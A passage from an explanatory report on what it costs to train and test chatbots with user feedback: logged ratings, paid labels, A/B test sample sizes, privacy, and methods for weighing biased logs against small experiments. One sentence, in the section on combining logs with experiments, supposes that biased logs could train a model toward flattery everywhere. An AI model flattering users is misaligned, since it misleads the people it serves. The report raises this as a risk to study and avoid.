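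Most of the ratings are also positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that in data on Anthropic's Claude, 75.7 percent of ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4 percent in November. The paper cautions that the people who rate are self-selected and that the chats they rate may differ from ordinary ones. If three-quarters of ratings are positive, a developer that wants equal numbers of good and bad examples has to discard half of what it collects.

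A thumbs-up is also less informative than a comparison, because it doesn't show which other answer the user would have liked less. Lambert points to a training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, that can learn from individual ratings.

Users also give feedback in what they type next, such as "that still doesn't compile", and they do this much more often than they leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* estimates users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages, with a method that could be applied to about 83 percent of user turns. But a person or a model has to read the messages. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used a model to search whole conversations for feedback. If that costs a cent per conversation, and one conversation in ten contains a useful comment, each useful comment costs ten cents. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025),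 which annotated 109 full conversations by hand, concludes that such feedback helps in understanding users but is a noisy training signal.

#### Protecting the people in the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their families. A developer that wants to train on these conversations has to ask permission where the law or its own policy requires it, leave out users who decline, remove personal details and control who can see the rest. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, so a developer must build and maintain a system that can find one person's records among millions. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

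When a user rates a single message, the developer can collect a lot of personal material. The Claude data in *Who's in Charge?* include every turn of the conversation before the rated message, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones.

Public datasets need much less of this work. Liu and colleagues used a model to scan their 40 million comparisons for personal information. It flagged 0.07 percent, and most of the flagged items that people then checked were harmless. More than 99 percent of the 40 million comparisons contained prompts or answers written by models, so few involved a real person's private life.

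Some developers also pay people to read chats. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media investigation, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses from the model. OpenAI removes usernames and uses a model called Privacy Filter to detect and delete personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Some tasks also come with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they live. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

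Project Lily combines the two sources. Users supply the prompts and contractors supply the judgements, so OpenAI pays for labels and also has to protect private conversations. In return, it gets trained raters' opinions on questions people really ask. It also risks its reputation, because some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, and a person who works with the prompts doubted that users know contractors read them.

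### Volume does not replace checking

A developer could try to save money by collecting many records and checking none. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million comparisons. They added 12 million unchecked pairs, and the resulting reward model did no better than one trained on their small starting set.

The model kept improving as the researchers added more checked pairs. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 percent of the total, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Human guidance accounted for much of the gain. After eight rounds of filtering, the model trained with human guidance scored 83, while those trained on data filtered only by models scored about 74.

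This evidence applies only indirectly to user logs, because the pairs came from public datasets and mostly contained model-written text. It shows that unchecked data can be of very little use even with millions of records, but not how much of the problem was due to confounding.

Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a budget across three grades of data. In their example, pairs that people check cost $0.50 each, pairs that models label with human examples to guide them cost $0.05, and pairs that go through a mostly automatic filter cost $0.01. A developer with $50,000 would spend all of it on 50,000 of the first grade and 500,000 of the second. The example also includes several million of the third, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

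### The price of 100,000 usable judgements

The table below applies the cost formula to six ways of getting 100,000 usable judgements. A judgement is usable if it has passed the developer's checks, though it can still be confounded. The prices exclude legal penalties and the harm from any remaining errors.

The assumptions are as follows:

- **Paid labels** cost $1 from generalists and $10 from experts, in line with Lambert's range. A second person rates one item in five, and the developer discards a fifth of the labels.
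- **AI feedback** costs $0.01 per judgement. The developer asks twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and keeps the 80 percent of cases in which the two verdicts match.
- **Thumbs ratings** lose half their number when the developer balances good and bad examples, and a fifth of the remainder for privacy or quality reasons, which leaves 40 percent. A model reads each rated chat for $0.01. In one version, a contractor also reads it for $1.
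- **Follow-up comments** require a model to read every conversation for $0.01, and one conversation in ten yields a usable comment.
- **Fixed costs** are $20,000 for writing and testing instructions, or $300,000 for building the logging, consent and privacy systems. These two figures and the discard rates are illustrative guesses.

| Source | Raw record | Checking, per record | Usable share | Fixed cost | First 100,000 usable | Next 100,000 usable |
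|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | $0.01 | $0.01 | 80% | $20,000 | $22,500 | $2,500 |
| Paid labels, generalists | $1 | $0.20 | 80% | $20,000 | $170,000 | $150,000 |
| Paid labels, experts | $10 | $2 | 80% | $20,000 | $1,520,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Thumbs ratings, read by a model | About $0 | $0.01 | 40% | $300,000 | $302,500 | $2,500 |
| Thumbs ratings, also read by a contractor | About $0 | $1.01 | 40% | $300,000 | $552,500 | $252,500 |
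| Follow-up comments | About $0 | $0.01 | 10% | $300,000 | $310,000 | $10,000 |

Logged feedback is the cheapest source per raw record. For the first 100,000 usable judgements, though, it costs more than AI feedback or generalists' labels, because the developer has to build the system first. After that, thumbs ratings cost as little as AI feedback if a model reads the rated chats. If contractors have to read every rated chat, each usable rating costs more than a new label from a generalist.

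If a model does the reading, thumbs ratings become cheaper overall than generalists' labels after about 190,000 usable judgements. A company that already records conversations for billing or safety would break even after fewer judgements, since it has already paid for part of the system. Confounded feedback is therefore cheaper than human labels mainly for large, established developers. AI feedback costs them about as little, so a tight budget could lead a developer to replace human labellers with a judging model instead of relying on logs.

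Large developers can also collect ratings faster. At the rating rate in Cider Chat, 100,000 usable thumbs ratings require about 42 million responses. A chatbot that gives 100 million responses a day would reach that total in ten hours, but one that gives 100,000 a day would need almost fourteen months.

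## What randomized tests on users cost

Randomized tests depend on traffic even more than logs do. A company that already has the testing software pays very little to start another test, but the test occupies some of its users for days or weeks. Spotify's guide to *sample size* treats this as a drawback, because a test that runs longer than necessary takes capacity from another team's experiment. In a chatbot, only one model can write a given reply, so tests of different models must divide the users.

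A single test may also use up tens of thousands of ratings to answer one question, such as whether version B beats version A.

### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose a developer shows each of two versions to a separate random group of users and collects *n* ratings per group. Let σ be the standard deviation of a rating and δ the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The difference between the two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*).

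By convention, the developer announces a difference only if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the versions are equally good, that happens 5 percent of the time. The developer also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference of size δ, which statisticians call 80 percent power. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would fall short of the bar half the time. As the blog post *Statistical Testing* explains, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So

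δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/*n*)

and therefore

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe 16σ²/δ² as a rule of thumb for the sample size per group that is widely used in universities and industry, where σ² is the variance and δ is the change to be detected. For an approval rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 when half of ratings are positive. Detecting a one-percentage-point change then takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 ratings per group. If only 1 percent of users leave a rating, the developer needs 4 million users per group.

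| Change from a 50% approval rate | Ratings per group | Users per group if 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 40,000 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 | 16 million |

Detecting a difference half as large takes a sample four times as large. A start-up with 100,000 users would get about 500 ratings per group, enough to detect a change of about nine points or more. It could therefore detect strong dislike of a new version but would miss a slight preference for it.

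### Why money is harder to measure than approval

Advertising is the classic example of how large tests can get. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of online advertising in total. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an estimated return of zero would mean the true return could plausibly be anywhere from −50 to +50 percent.

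A 2013 working version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, gives figures for a typical retail campaign. The advertising costs $0.14 per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, so a 25 percent return requires $0.35 of extra sales per person. But sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, since most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The rule of thumb gives 16 × (75 / 0.35)², or about 735,000 people per group, to detect that the campaign did anything. Distinguishing a 25 percent return from breaking even requires detecting a difference of $0.07 in sales per person, which takes 25 times as many people, about 18 million per group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million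 person-weeks.

Despite numbers like these, Lewis and Rao argue that logged data do worse than randomized tests. An ad that costs half a cent per person and earns $30 from each extra buyer breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. Suppose advertisers aim it at people who are already ten percentage points more likely to buy. Comparing these people with people who didn't see the ad would then give an error of 600 times the ad's effect. This error is bias, so a larger log would not shrink it.

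Approval of a chatbot's answers varies much less, relative to its average, than sales do. At a 50 percent approval rate, the standard deviation equals the average, while for retail sales it is about ten times the average. A test on sales therefore needs about 100 times as many people to detect the same percentage change. Subscriptions probably resemble sales, because few users sign up or cancel in a given week. This gives a developer that cares about revenue a reason to test on ratings instead, even if ratings are a poorer outcome measure.

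### Costs beyond the sample

A randomized test gives some users the worse version. Often the new version is the risky one, but sometimes the control group loses out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that trials of how much AI speeds up people's work are increasingly expensive because participants lose more and more by going without AI.

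METR therefore tried logs as a cheaper substitute. It had a model use 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But staff chose which tasks to give the agent, so the estimate may not hold for the rest of their work. METR was measuring productivity, not training a model, but it tried logs for the reason the budget claim predicts.

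#### Computation and delay

Some tests generate two answers to each prompt. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* recommends "shadow" experiments, in which the current and new versions both answer a real user's prompt but the user sees only the current version's answer. If the developer shows both answers and asks the user to choose, the extra computation can cost less than a label. For example, if each extra answer costs one cent and one in ten users chooses, each recorded choice costs ten cents.

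Running several versions of a model also takes more hardware. Even a version that serves 1 percent of users must be fully loaded on enough chips to answer quickly. Microsoft advises teams to introduce a new feature gradually, partly to make sure they have enough capacity.

The test also delays the release, and a company can't always shorten the delay by adding users. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the number of days and the share of users as separate choices. Extra days add less information than new users would, because many of the same people return and behave much as they did the week before. But in a short test, a feature can seem better than it is because it's new. Microsoft suggests tracking whether users keep returning to a feature, because use may drop after the first few days.

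Some outcomes take even longer to measure. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that many medical trials have to follow people for much longer than technology companies' tests do. A developer that wanted to know whether its advice healed sprained ankles would have to follow users until their ankles had had time to heal.

#### Interference between the two groups

A randomized test assumes that one user's result doesn't depend on which version other users got. That assumption fails if both versions keep learning from the same pool of data during the test. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five methods for recommending one of 11 items. "Greedy" methods always showed the item that looked best so far, while others sometimes tried an uncertain item to learn more about it.

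When all five methods learned from their pooled data, the greedy ones did very well because they could use data from the methods that explored. Thompson sampling, which explores, clearly beat the rest when each method learned only from its own data. A company that relied on the first test would have released a method that does worse when it has only its own data to learn from.

Keeping the data apart prevents this, but at best it halves the training data for each model. Jeunen thinks this loss and the convenience of a single database explain why companies usually pool the data. Companies also care more about improving their figures than about measuring each effect accurately.

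*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes weighting the pooled data instead. Suppose a video site gives half its users a version that recommends more long videos, and 80 percent of the records for long videos come from that half. The site would weight every long-video record by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 when training the new version's model and by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 when training the current one's. In Si's simulations, this method produced estimates with less bias and variance than the alternatives, but it depends on estimating those shares correctly.

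Chatbot developers can avoid the problem by freezing both models during the test. The problem would be more serious if a company like Cursor, which can retrain its coding agent every few hours, compared two training methods while both were learning from the same users.

#### When a test is worth its cost

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set the cost of exposing users to a test against the cost of releasing the wrong version. In simplified form,

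expected loss = (users in the test × cost per test user) + (all users × loss per user × probability of a wrong decision)

Suppose the one-point test from the table uses 8 million people and costs the company five cents per person in worse answers, computation and delay, or $400,000 in total. If the test cuts the probability of a wrong decision from 30 to 5 percent, and a wrong decision costs ten cents per user, the test saves an average of 2.5 cents for every user of the product and pays for itself once there are 16 million users. These prices are invented, but the benefit of a test grows with the number of users while the sample it needs does not, so large companies can justify tests that small ones cannot.

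### Whether people object to being tested on

Companies also risk annoying their users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests.

*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine topics. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, without testing either, but disapproved of a randomized experiment to find out which was better.

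Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for the aversion to experiments. Suppose 10 percent of users object to terse answers and a different 10 percent object to detailed ones. A test that includes both could draw objections from 20 percent, even if nobody minds testing. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the experiment with whichever policy each person liked least. The experiments averaged 3.48 for acceptability and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. However, each original participant had rated only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to simulate pairs of ratings using a correlation they measured in 99 new people.

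Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same people about both policies and the experiment in five preregistered studies, which removed the need for simulation. People often objected to the experiment even when they approved of both policies. Mazar and colleagues later repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that this aversion to experiments was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition reproduced the original result and that the variations changed the scenarios in several ways at once.

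Some people probably dislike experiments in themselves, but what a company tests is likely to matter more. Dietvorst and colleagues point to the dating site OkCupid, which lied to some users about how well they matched. People would have objected to the lie whether or not the site had chosen those users at random.

Recent complaints about AI companies have focused on secrecy and on testing paying customers. *Critique of Anthropic's A/B Testing on Claude Code for Paying Users*, a post by a user called ramoz, argues that silent tests of Claude Code's features disrupt people's work, and that a professional tool should not change this way without consent. Ramoz later revised the post to be fairer to Anthropic.

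Another test confused people who weren't in it. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an April test meant to affect about 2 percent of new signups. Anthropic had changed its public landing page and documentation to match, so everyone else saw the new terms too. An employee called this a mistake and said the company had changed the pages back. Willison called the afternoon a "trust bonfire". Neither case shows how many customers left, if any, so this cost is hard to estimate.

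### How companies make tests cheaper

Most of the fixed cost comes from the system that assigns users, records outcomes and calculates results. Companies can build this system or buy it. OpenAI bought one when it acquired the testing company Statsig in 2025. Once the system is running, another test can cost almost nothing to set up. The news site Upworthy ran 32,487 headline tests between January 2013 and April 2015, nearly 40 a day.

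Even an inexpensive test can be too small to detect a modest effect. Persson and colleagues selected 3,603 pairs of Upworthy headlines, and the median headline had 3,178 views. If 1 percent of viewers click, a test of that size can reliably detect only an increase to about 1.7 percent or more. But a company can pool small tests that ask the same question. In 417 of the pairs, only one headline was a question. Pooling those pairs showed that phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.024.

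Companies can also reduce the sample that a test needs, in three main ways.

**Variance reduction** adjusts a test's results for what the company already knows about each user, such as their past ratings. This helps because some people approve of nearly everything and others of very little. If past and current ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes 0.7² = 49 percent of the variance, so the one-point test needs about 20,000 ratings per group instead of 40,000. Lewis and Rao adjusted for earlier purchases in many of their experiments and still got wide intervals.

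In **side-by-side comparisons**, each person judges both versions, so differences between people cancel out. Suppose 5.5 percent of users would approve only of the new version's answer, 4.5 percent would approve only of the old one's, and the rest would judge both alike. The new version is again one point better. The variance of the difference within each person is about 0.1, so the test needs 2.8² × 0.1 / 0.01², or about 7,800 people, instead of 80,000 across two groups. The reduction is smaller if people's verdicts on the two versions differ more often. This method also can't measure whether a version brings people back, because everyone has seen both. Microsoft's shadow experiments have the same advantage for measures such as speed and cost, but they can't measure users' reactions to the hidden answer.

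**Early stopping** lets the developer end a test once the result is clear. Checking an ordinary test five times and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false alarm rate from 5 to about 14 percent, so the developer needs a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a difference of about 2.4 standard errors keeps the rate at 5 percent. If the developer plans for 40,000 ratings per group and the true difference is two points, the test has a better than even chance of ending at the first check, after 8,000 ratings per group. If the true difference is only one point, the stricter threshold makes the test somewhat more likely to miss it.

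### Replacing users with a model's predictions

A more radical saving would be to run the test on a language model instead of on people. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published by Spotify in August 2026, summarizes work by Persson and colleagues, researchers at the company. They give two conditions under which a model's predictions can reveal the effect on users.

The first is surrogacy. Once the developer knows the model's prediction and the user's characteristics, knowing which version the user saw must not help predict that user's behaviour. This would fail if a new version also loaded more slowly and the model read only the text. The second is comparability. The relationship between predictions and behaviour must be the same in the new test as in the past tests the developer learned it from.

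The researchers tried the idea on the 417 Upworthy tests with question headlines. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times to predict each headline's click rate and averaged the answers. To calibrate these predictions, they used results from real users to fit a formula that converts predicted click rates into actual ones. They tried a linear formula and two machine-learning methods that are more flexible.

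| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate | Share of the effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 points | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 points | 48% |
| Calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 points | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 points | 68% |

The raw predictions got the direction of the effect right but greatly understated its size. A company that relied on them would underestimate how much its changes matter, and asking the model more times would not entirely remove the bias.

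Spotify says that the flexible methods recovered the effect, because the remaining gap was within sampling error. That is generous, since the estimates were still about a third too small and the data were too noisy to settle the matter. For the random forest, the data are consistent with any shortfall from zero to about four-fifths.

Headlines are also an unusually easy case, as Spotify acknowledges. The changes are short pieces of text, the outcome is a click, and thousands of past tests exist for calibration. For a new kind of product change, nobody can check the two conditions without testing on users, and a calibration may stop working when the provider updates the model. Spotify recommends using predictions to screen out poor ideas before a test, or to reduce variance within one.

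Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a related shortcut, in which a company scores outputs offline and tests only the changes whose scores leave it unsure. His rule uses past offline scores and test results to decide whether to release a change, drop it or test it. In his example of a customer support agent, offline gains explain 60 percent of the variation in true user outcomes, which is a strong relationship. If the company accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each decision, his figures imply that it could release about 7 percent of changes and drop 2 or 3 percent without a test, but would still have to test the other 90 percent. When he applied the rule to 183 changes from the Upworthy data, where the relationship was weak, all of them needed a test under the rule.

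Even a company with reliable offline scores would have to keep running some tests. If it released high-scoring changes without testing them, it would stop learning whether high scores still lead to better results for users. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of those changes.

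## When logged feedback is good enough for its price

A developer that cannot afford a large randomized test may have to choose between a small test, which will be noisy, and a large log, which will be biased. Which is more accurate depends mostly on the size of the bias and how much the developer can spend per question.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users approve of terse answers to medical questions. Its estimate will miss the true share by *b* + *e*, where *b* is the bias and *e* is chance error, which averages zero. The squared error is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term also averages zero, and the average of *e*² is the variance, so

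expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a logged rating costs $0.001 and an experimental one costs $2. Logged ratings overstate approval by five percentage points, a bias of 0.05, and experimental ratings have no bias. If about half of users approve, one rating has a variance of 0.25, and the average of *n* ratings has a variance of 0.25/*n*.

For $20, the developer can buy 20,000 logged ratings or ten experimental ones. The log's expected squared error is then about 0.0025, nearly all of it from bias, and the experiment's is 0.25/10 = 0.025. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 5 points for the log and 16 points for the experiment. More money hardly improves the log. The experiment keeps improving and catches up at 100 ratings, because 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The threshold is therefore about $200:

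threshold = price of an experimental rating × variance of one rating / bias² = 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² = $200

The price of logged ratings barely affects the threshold. If checking raises the cost of a usable logged rating to 2.5 cents, the threshold falls only to $197.50. The bias has a much larger effect because the formula squares it. A bias of 10 points lowers the threshold to $50, and a bias of 1 point raises it to $5,000.

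Comparing two versions of a model costs four times as much as measuring one equally precisely, because each version gets only half of the ratings and the chance errors of both averages add up. If the log's estimate of the difference is biased by five points, an experiment becomes more accurate than the log above $800. In the earlier medical chatbot example, the log misjudged the gap between terse and detailed answers by 24 points, so an experiment would be more accurate after about 17 ratings, which cost $35.

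### How the number of questions changes the choice

At $200 per question, a developer with 10,000 separate questions would need about $2 million before experimental data became the better purchase. With $500,000, it could afford 25 experimental ratings per question, which would give a typical error of 10 points, while the log would be off by 5. With the same budget and 100 questions, a developer could buy 2,500 ratings for each and reduce the error to 1 point. A developer with little money or many questions can therefore rationally buy biased data, even if it knows about the bias.

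It is hard to say how many separate preferences a reward model has to learn. It does not need a separate experiment for every prompt, because it learns patterns that hold across prompts. If people want terse answers to all medical questions, ratings from every medical topic are evidence of that one preference, so the experiment becomes affordable much sooner.

Errors in the same direction also do more harm than one would expect from the per-question figures. Suppose the log overstates the appeal of flattery by five points on each of the 10,000 questions. Averaging over the questions would not reduce this error, and training would push the model toward flattery everywhere. The chance errors in the $500,000 experiment would mostly cancel out, so its 250,000 ratings would measure the average appeal of flattery to within about 0.1 points.

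A developer often needs only to pick the better of two options. If a log overstates approval of both by the same amount, the developer will still pick the right one. Even if the log's estimate of the difference is off by five points, the developer will choose correctly when the true difference is ten. With a $200 experiment that collects 50 ratings for each option, the developer would choose correctly only about 84 percent of the time at that difference. But if the true difference is three points and the five-point error favors the worse option, a large log leads to the wrong choice every time, while the small experiment leads to the right one about 62 percent of the time. Logs are therefore most useful for finding large differences.

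### Combining a log with a small experiment

A developer can also average the two estimates, giving the log a weight *w* and the experiment a weight of 1 − *w*. If the log is large enough for its variance to be negligible, the expected squared error is

*w*²*b*² + (1 − *w*)²*v*

where *v* is the experiment's variance. This is smallest when

*w* = *v* / (*v* + *b*²)

The table applies this formula to the same example, assuming that the developer already has the log. Errors are in percentage points.

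| Spent on the experiment | Error of the log alone | Error of the experiment alone | Best weight on the log | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 91% | 4.8 |
| $50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 80% | 4.5 |
| $200 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% | 3.5 |
| $1,000 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 17% | 2.0 |
| $5,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 |

The mixture helps most near the threshold, where it cuts the error by about 30 percent. Far above or below the threshold, it does little better than the more accurate source alone.

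A developer can't calculate the weight without knowing the log's bias, *b*, and can't learn *b* from the log itself. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 on an experiment and guesses that the bias is 1 point when it is really 5. It will give the log a weight of 83 percent and have an error of 4.2 points, nearly twice that of the experiment alone. Guessing too high is much safer. If the developer guesses 10 points, the error is 2.1 points.

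An experiment can measure the bias, which is the gap between the logged estimate and the true value. But an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point bias requires about 784 experimental ratings, which cost nearly $1,570. With that many ratings, the experiment alone is accurate to within 1.8 points, so the developer has little use for the log on that question.

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) examines the compromise of replacing *b* in the formula with the observed gap between the two estimates. If the bias is huge, so is the observed gap, so the log's weight falls toward zero and the error approaches that of the experiment alone. With a moderate bias, the mixture can be worse than the experiment alone, but the paper proves a limit on the damage. For a very large log and an experiment with normally distributed errors, that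 limit is about twice the experiment's expected squared error.

### Learning how biased a log is

A developer can also learn about bias from questions it already knows the answer to. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, consider a researcher who has one experiment and many observational studies of the same effect. If the researcher knows nothing about the biases, they should give the observational studies no weight, however many there are.

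If the biases average zero, however, each study's weight should be proportional to 1 / (its own variance + the variance of the biases), and the combined error shrinks toward zero as studies accumulate. But we usually have no reason to expect the biases to cancel. People who choose a chatbot tend to like it, so logs based on their choices are likely to be biased in the same direction.

Estimating the average bias from the same studies makes matters worse. The estimate of the effect goes back to the experiment's result, so the other studies add no information. The calculated margin of error still shrinks, which makes the researcher more confident than the evidence justifies.

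As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose the calibration study, an observational study of something whose true effect is known in advance, usually to be zero. When the true effect is zero, any measured effect must come from bias or chance. For example, a chatbot company might find a month in which two options on its menu ran the same model under different names. If users of one option gave higher ratings, the difference would show how much users' choice of option distorts the log.

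Suppose many such comparisons show an average bias of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The typical bias is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, as in the example above. The developer can subtract 4 points from each new estimate, which leaves an uncertain bias of about 3 points. This raises the threshold below which the log is the better purchase from $200 to about $556 per question.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on data from a 2007 experiment near Atlanta, in which a water utility sent households a letter comparing their water use with that of others in the county. They split the households into 100 groups and kept one as a small experiment. They reweighted the other 99 so that, for example, heavy users were more likely to have received the letter. They built the calibration studies from an imaginary letter with no effect.

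| Method | Estimated change in water use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Small experiment | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| Small experiment and biased studies, without calibration | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| Small experiment and biased studies, with calibration | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

Without calibration, the interval excluded the full experiment's estimate. The calibrated result was close to that estimate and about as precise. However, the researchers built the calibration studies to have the same bias as the others. A developer would have to find real cases for calibration and argue that their bias resembles the bias in the rest of its log.

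### Choosing where to spend the experimental budget

Experiments can rarely cover everything a developer wants to know. Suppose everyday questions account for 80 percent of a new model's overall effect on approval and medical questions for 20 percent, and the developer can afford to test only one kind. It will estimate the effect for the other kind from the log, which could be biased by the same unknown amount for either. Testing everyday questions leaves a fifth of that bias in the overall estimate, while testing medical questions leaves four-fifths, which makes the squared bias sixteen times as large.

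Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) offer a rule for such choices in *Learning What to Learn*. They divide each plan's variance by the smallest variance any plan could achieve, do the same for its worst-case squared bias, and prefer the plan whose larger ratio is lowest. If testing everyday questions gives twice the variance of testing medical ones, the variance and bias ratios are 2 and 1 for everyday questions, and 1 and 16 for medical questions. The developer should therefore test everyday questions, since their larger ratio is 2 rather than 16. The developer doesn't have to guess the unknown size of the bias, because it cancels out of the ratios.

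Their rule builds on research on how much accuracy is lost when the possible size of a bias is unknown. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) measures this loss as the percentage by which an estimate's worst-case squared error exceeds that of the best estimate for a known limit on the bias.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the rule to a plan for cash payments that encourage schooling in Kenya. Researchers could test conditional payments, unconditional payments or a jobs programme, and use evidence from an earlier programme in Mexico for what they didn't test. The rule needed a significantly smaller sample to match the accuracy of a plan that minimized variance alone.

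#### When the skew is visible

Cheap data are much more useful if the developer can see how they are skewed. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives the example of researchers measuring average body mass index in a state where 25 percent of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80 percent of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its share of active patients matches the state's. The researchers know these percentages but learn whether a patient is active only after paying for the measurement.

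With $1,000, the best plan is 152 measurements from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one. The analyst averages active and inactive people separately, then weights each average by that group's share of the state's population. Harding and colleagues compare plans by effective sample size, the number of perfectly representative measurements that would give an equally accurate estimate. Their formula gives about 529 for the best plan, 500 for the rural clinic alone and 346 for the urban clinic alone.

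The comparison is far more lopsided at the prices of a log. For $200, a developer could get 100 experimental ratings or 200,000 logged ones. If the log had the same skew as the urban clinic, its ratings would be about as informative as 69,000 representative ones. But this requires that active people at the two clinics be alike, and that inactive people be alike too. The medical chatbot's developer could use its log in the same way if the log recorded who was an expert and there were no other confounders.

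#### Paying for some correct answers

A developer may also have to divide a budget between correct answers and cheaper judgements of which of two model-written answers is closer to correct. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer always needs some correct answers, because without them the estimate does not approach the truth even as the amount of data grows. Whether to buy the cheaper judgements as well depends on how much information each adds for its price.

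### How well adjustment worked on Facebook

Adjusting for confounders works only if a company has recorded all of them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether Facebook's records are complete enough. They used 663 large advertising experiments in which Facebook had randomly assigned people to a test group that could see the ad or a control group that could not.

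Comparing the two groups gave the true effect of each ad. The researchers then tried to estimate that effect from the test group alone, by comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not. An advertiser that had never run an experiment would have to do the same.

In their 2022 draft of *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer adjusted for more than 5,000 features of users and experiments, including age, gender, interests, number of friends, recent purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users.

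The researchers tried two methods. Propensity score matching predicts each person's chance of seeing the ad and compares people with similar chances. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Double machine learning did better, but neither method did well.

| Outcome | Median true increase | Median error of the estimate |
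|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 19% | 107 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 6% | 62 points |

An error of 62 points could make an ad that raised purchases by 6 percent appear to have raised them by 68 percent. The errors were mostly overestimates. In the 2022 draft, the median true increase for final steps was 5 percent, but double machine learning gave a median of 24 percent and matching gave 64 percent.

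Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and the outcome depends on the competing bids and on what Facebook predicts about that user at that moment. Platforms typically do not keep all these details. Gordon and colleagues think storing them for billions of auctions a day would be so complex and expensive that experiments would often cost less. Storing the missing data would thus remove much of the log's price advantage.

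Adjustment came closer to the truth for ads aimed at a broad audience than for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. It also came closer when a smaller share of the test group had seen the ad, because that left more people for comparison.

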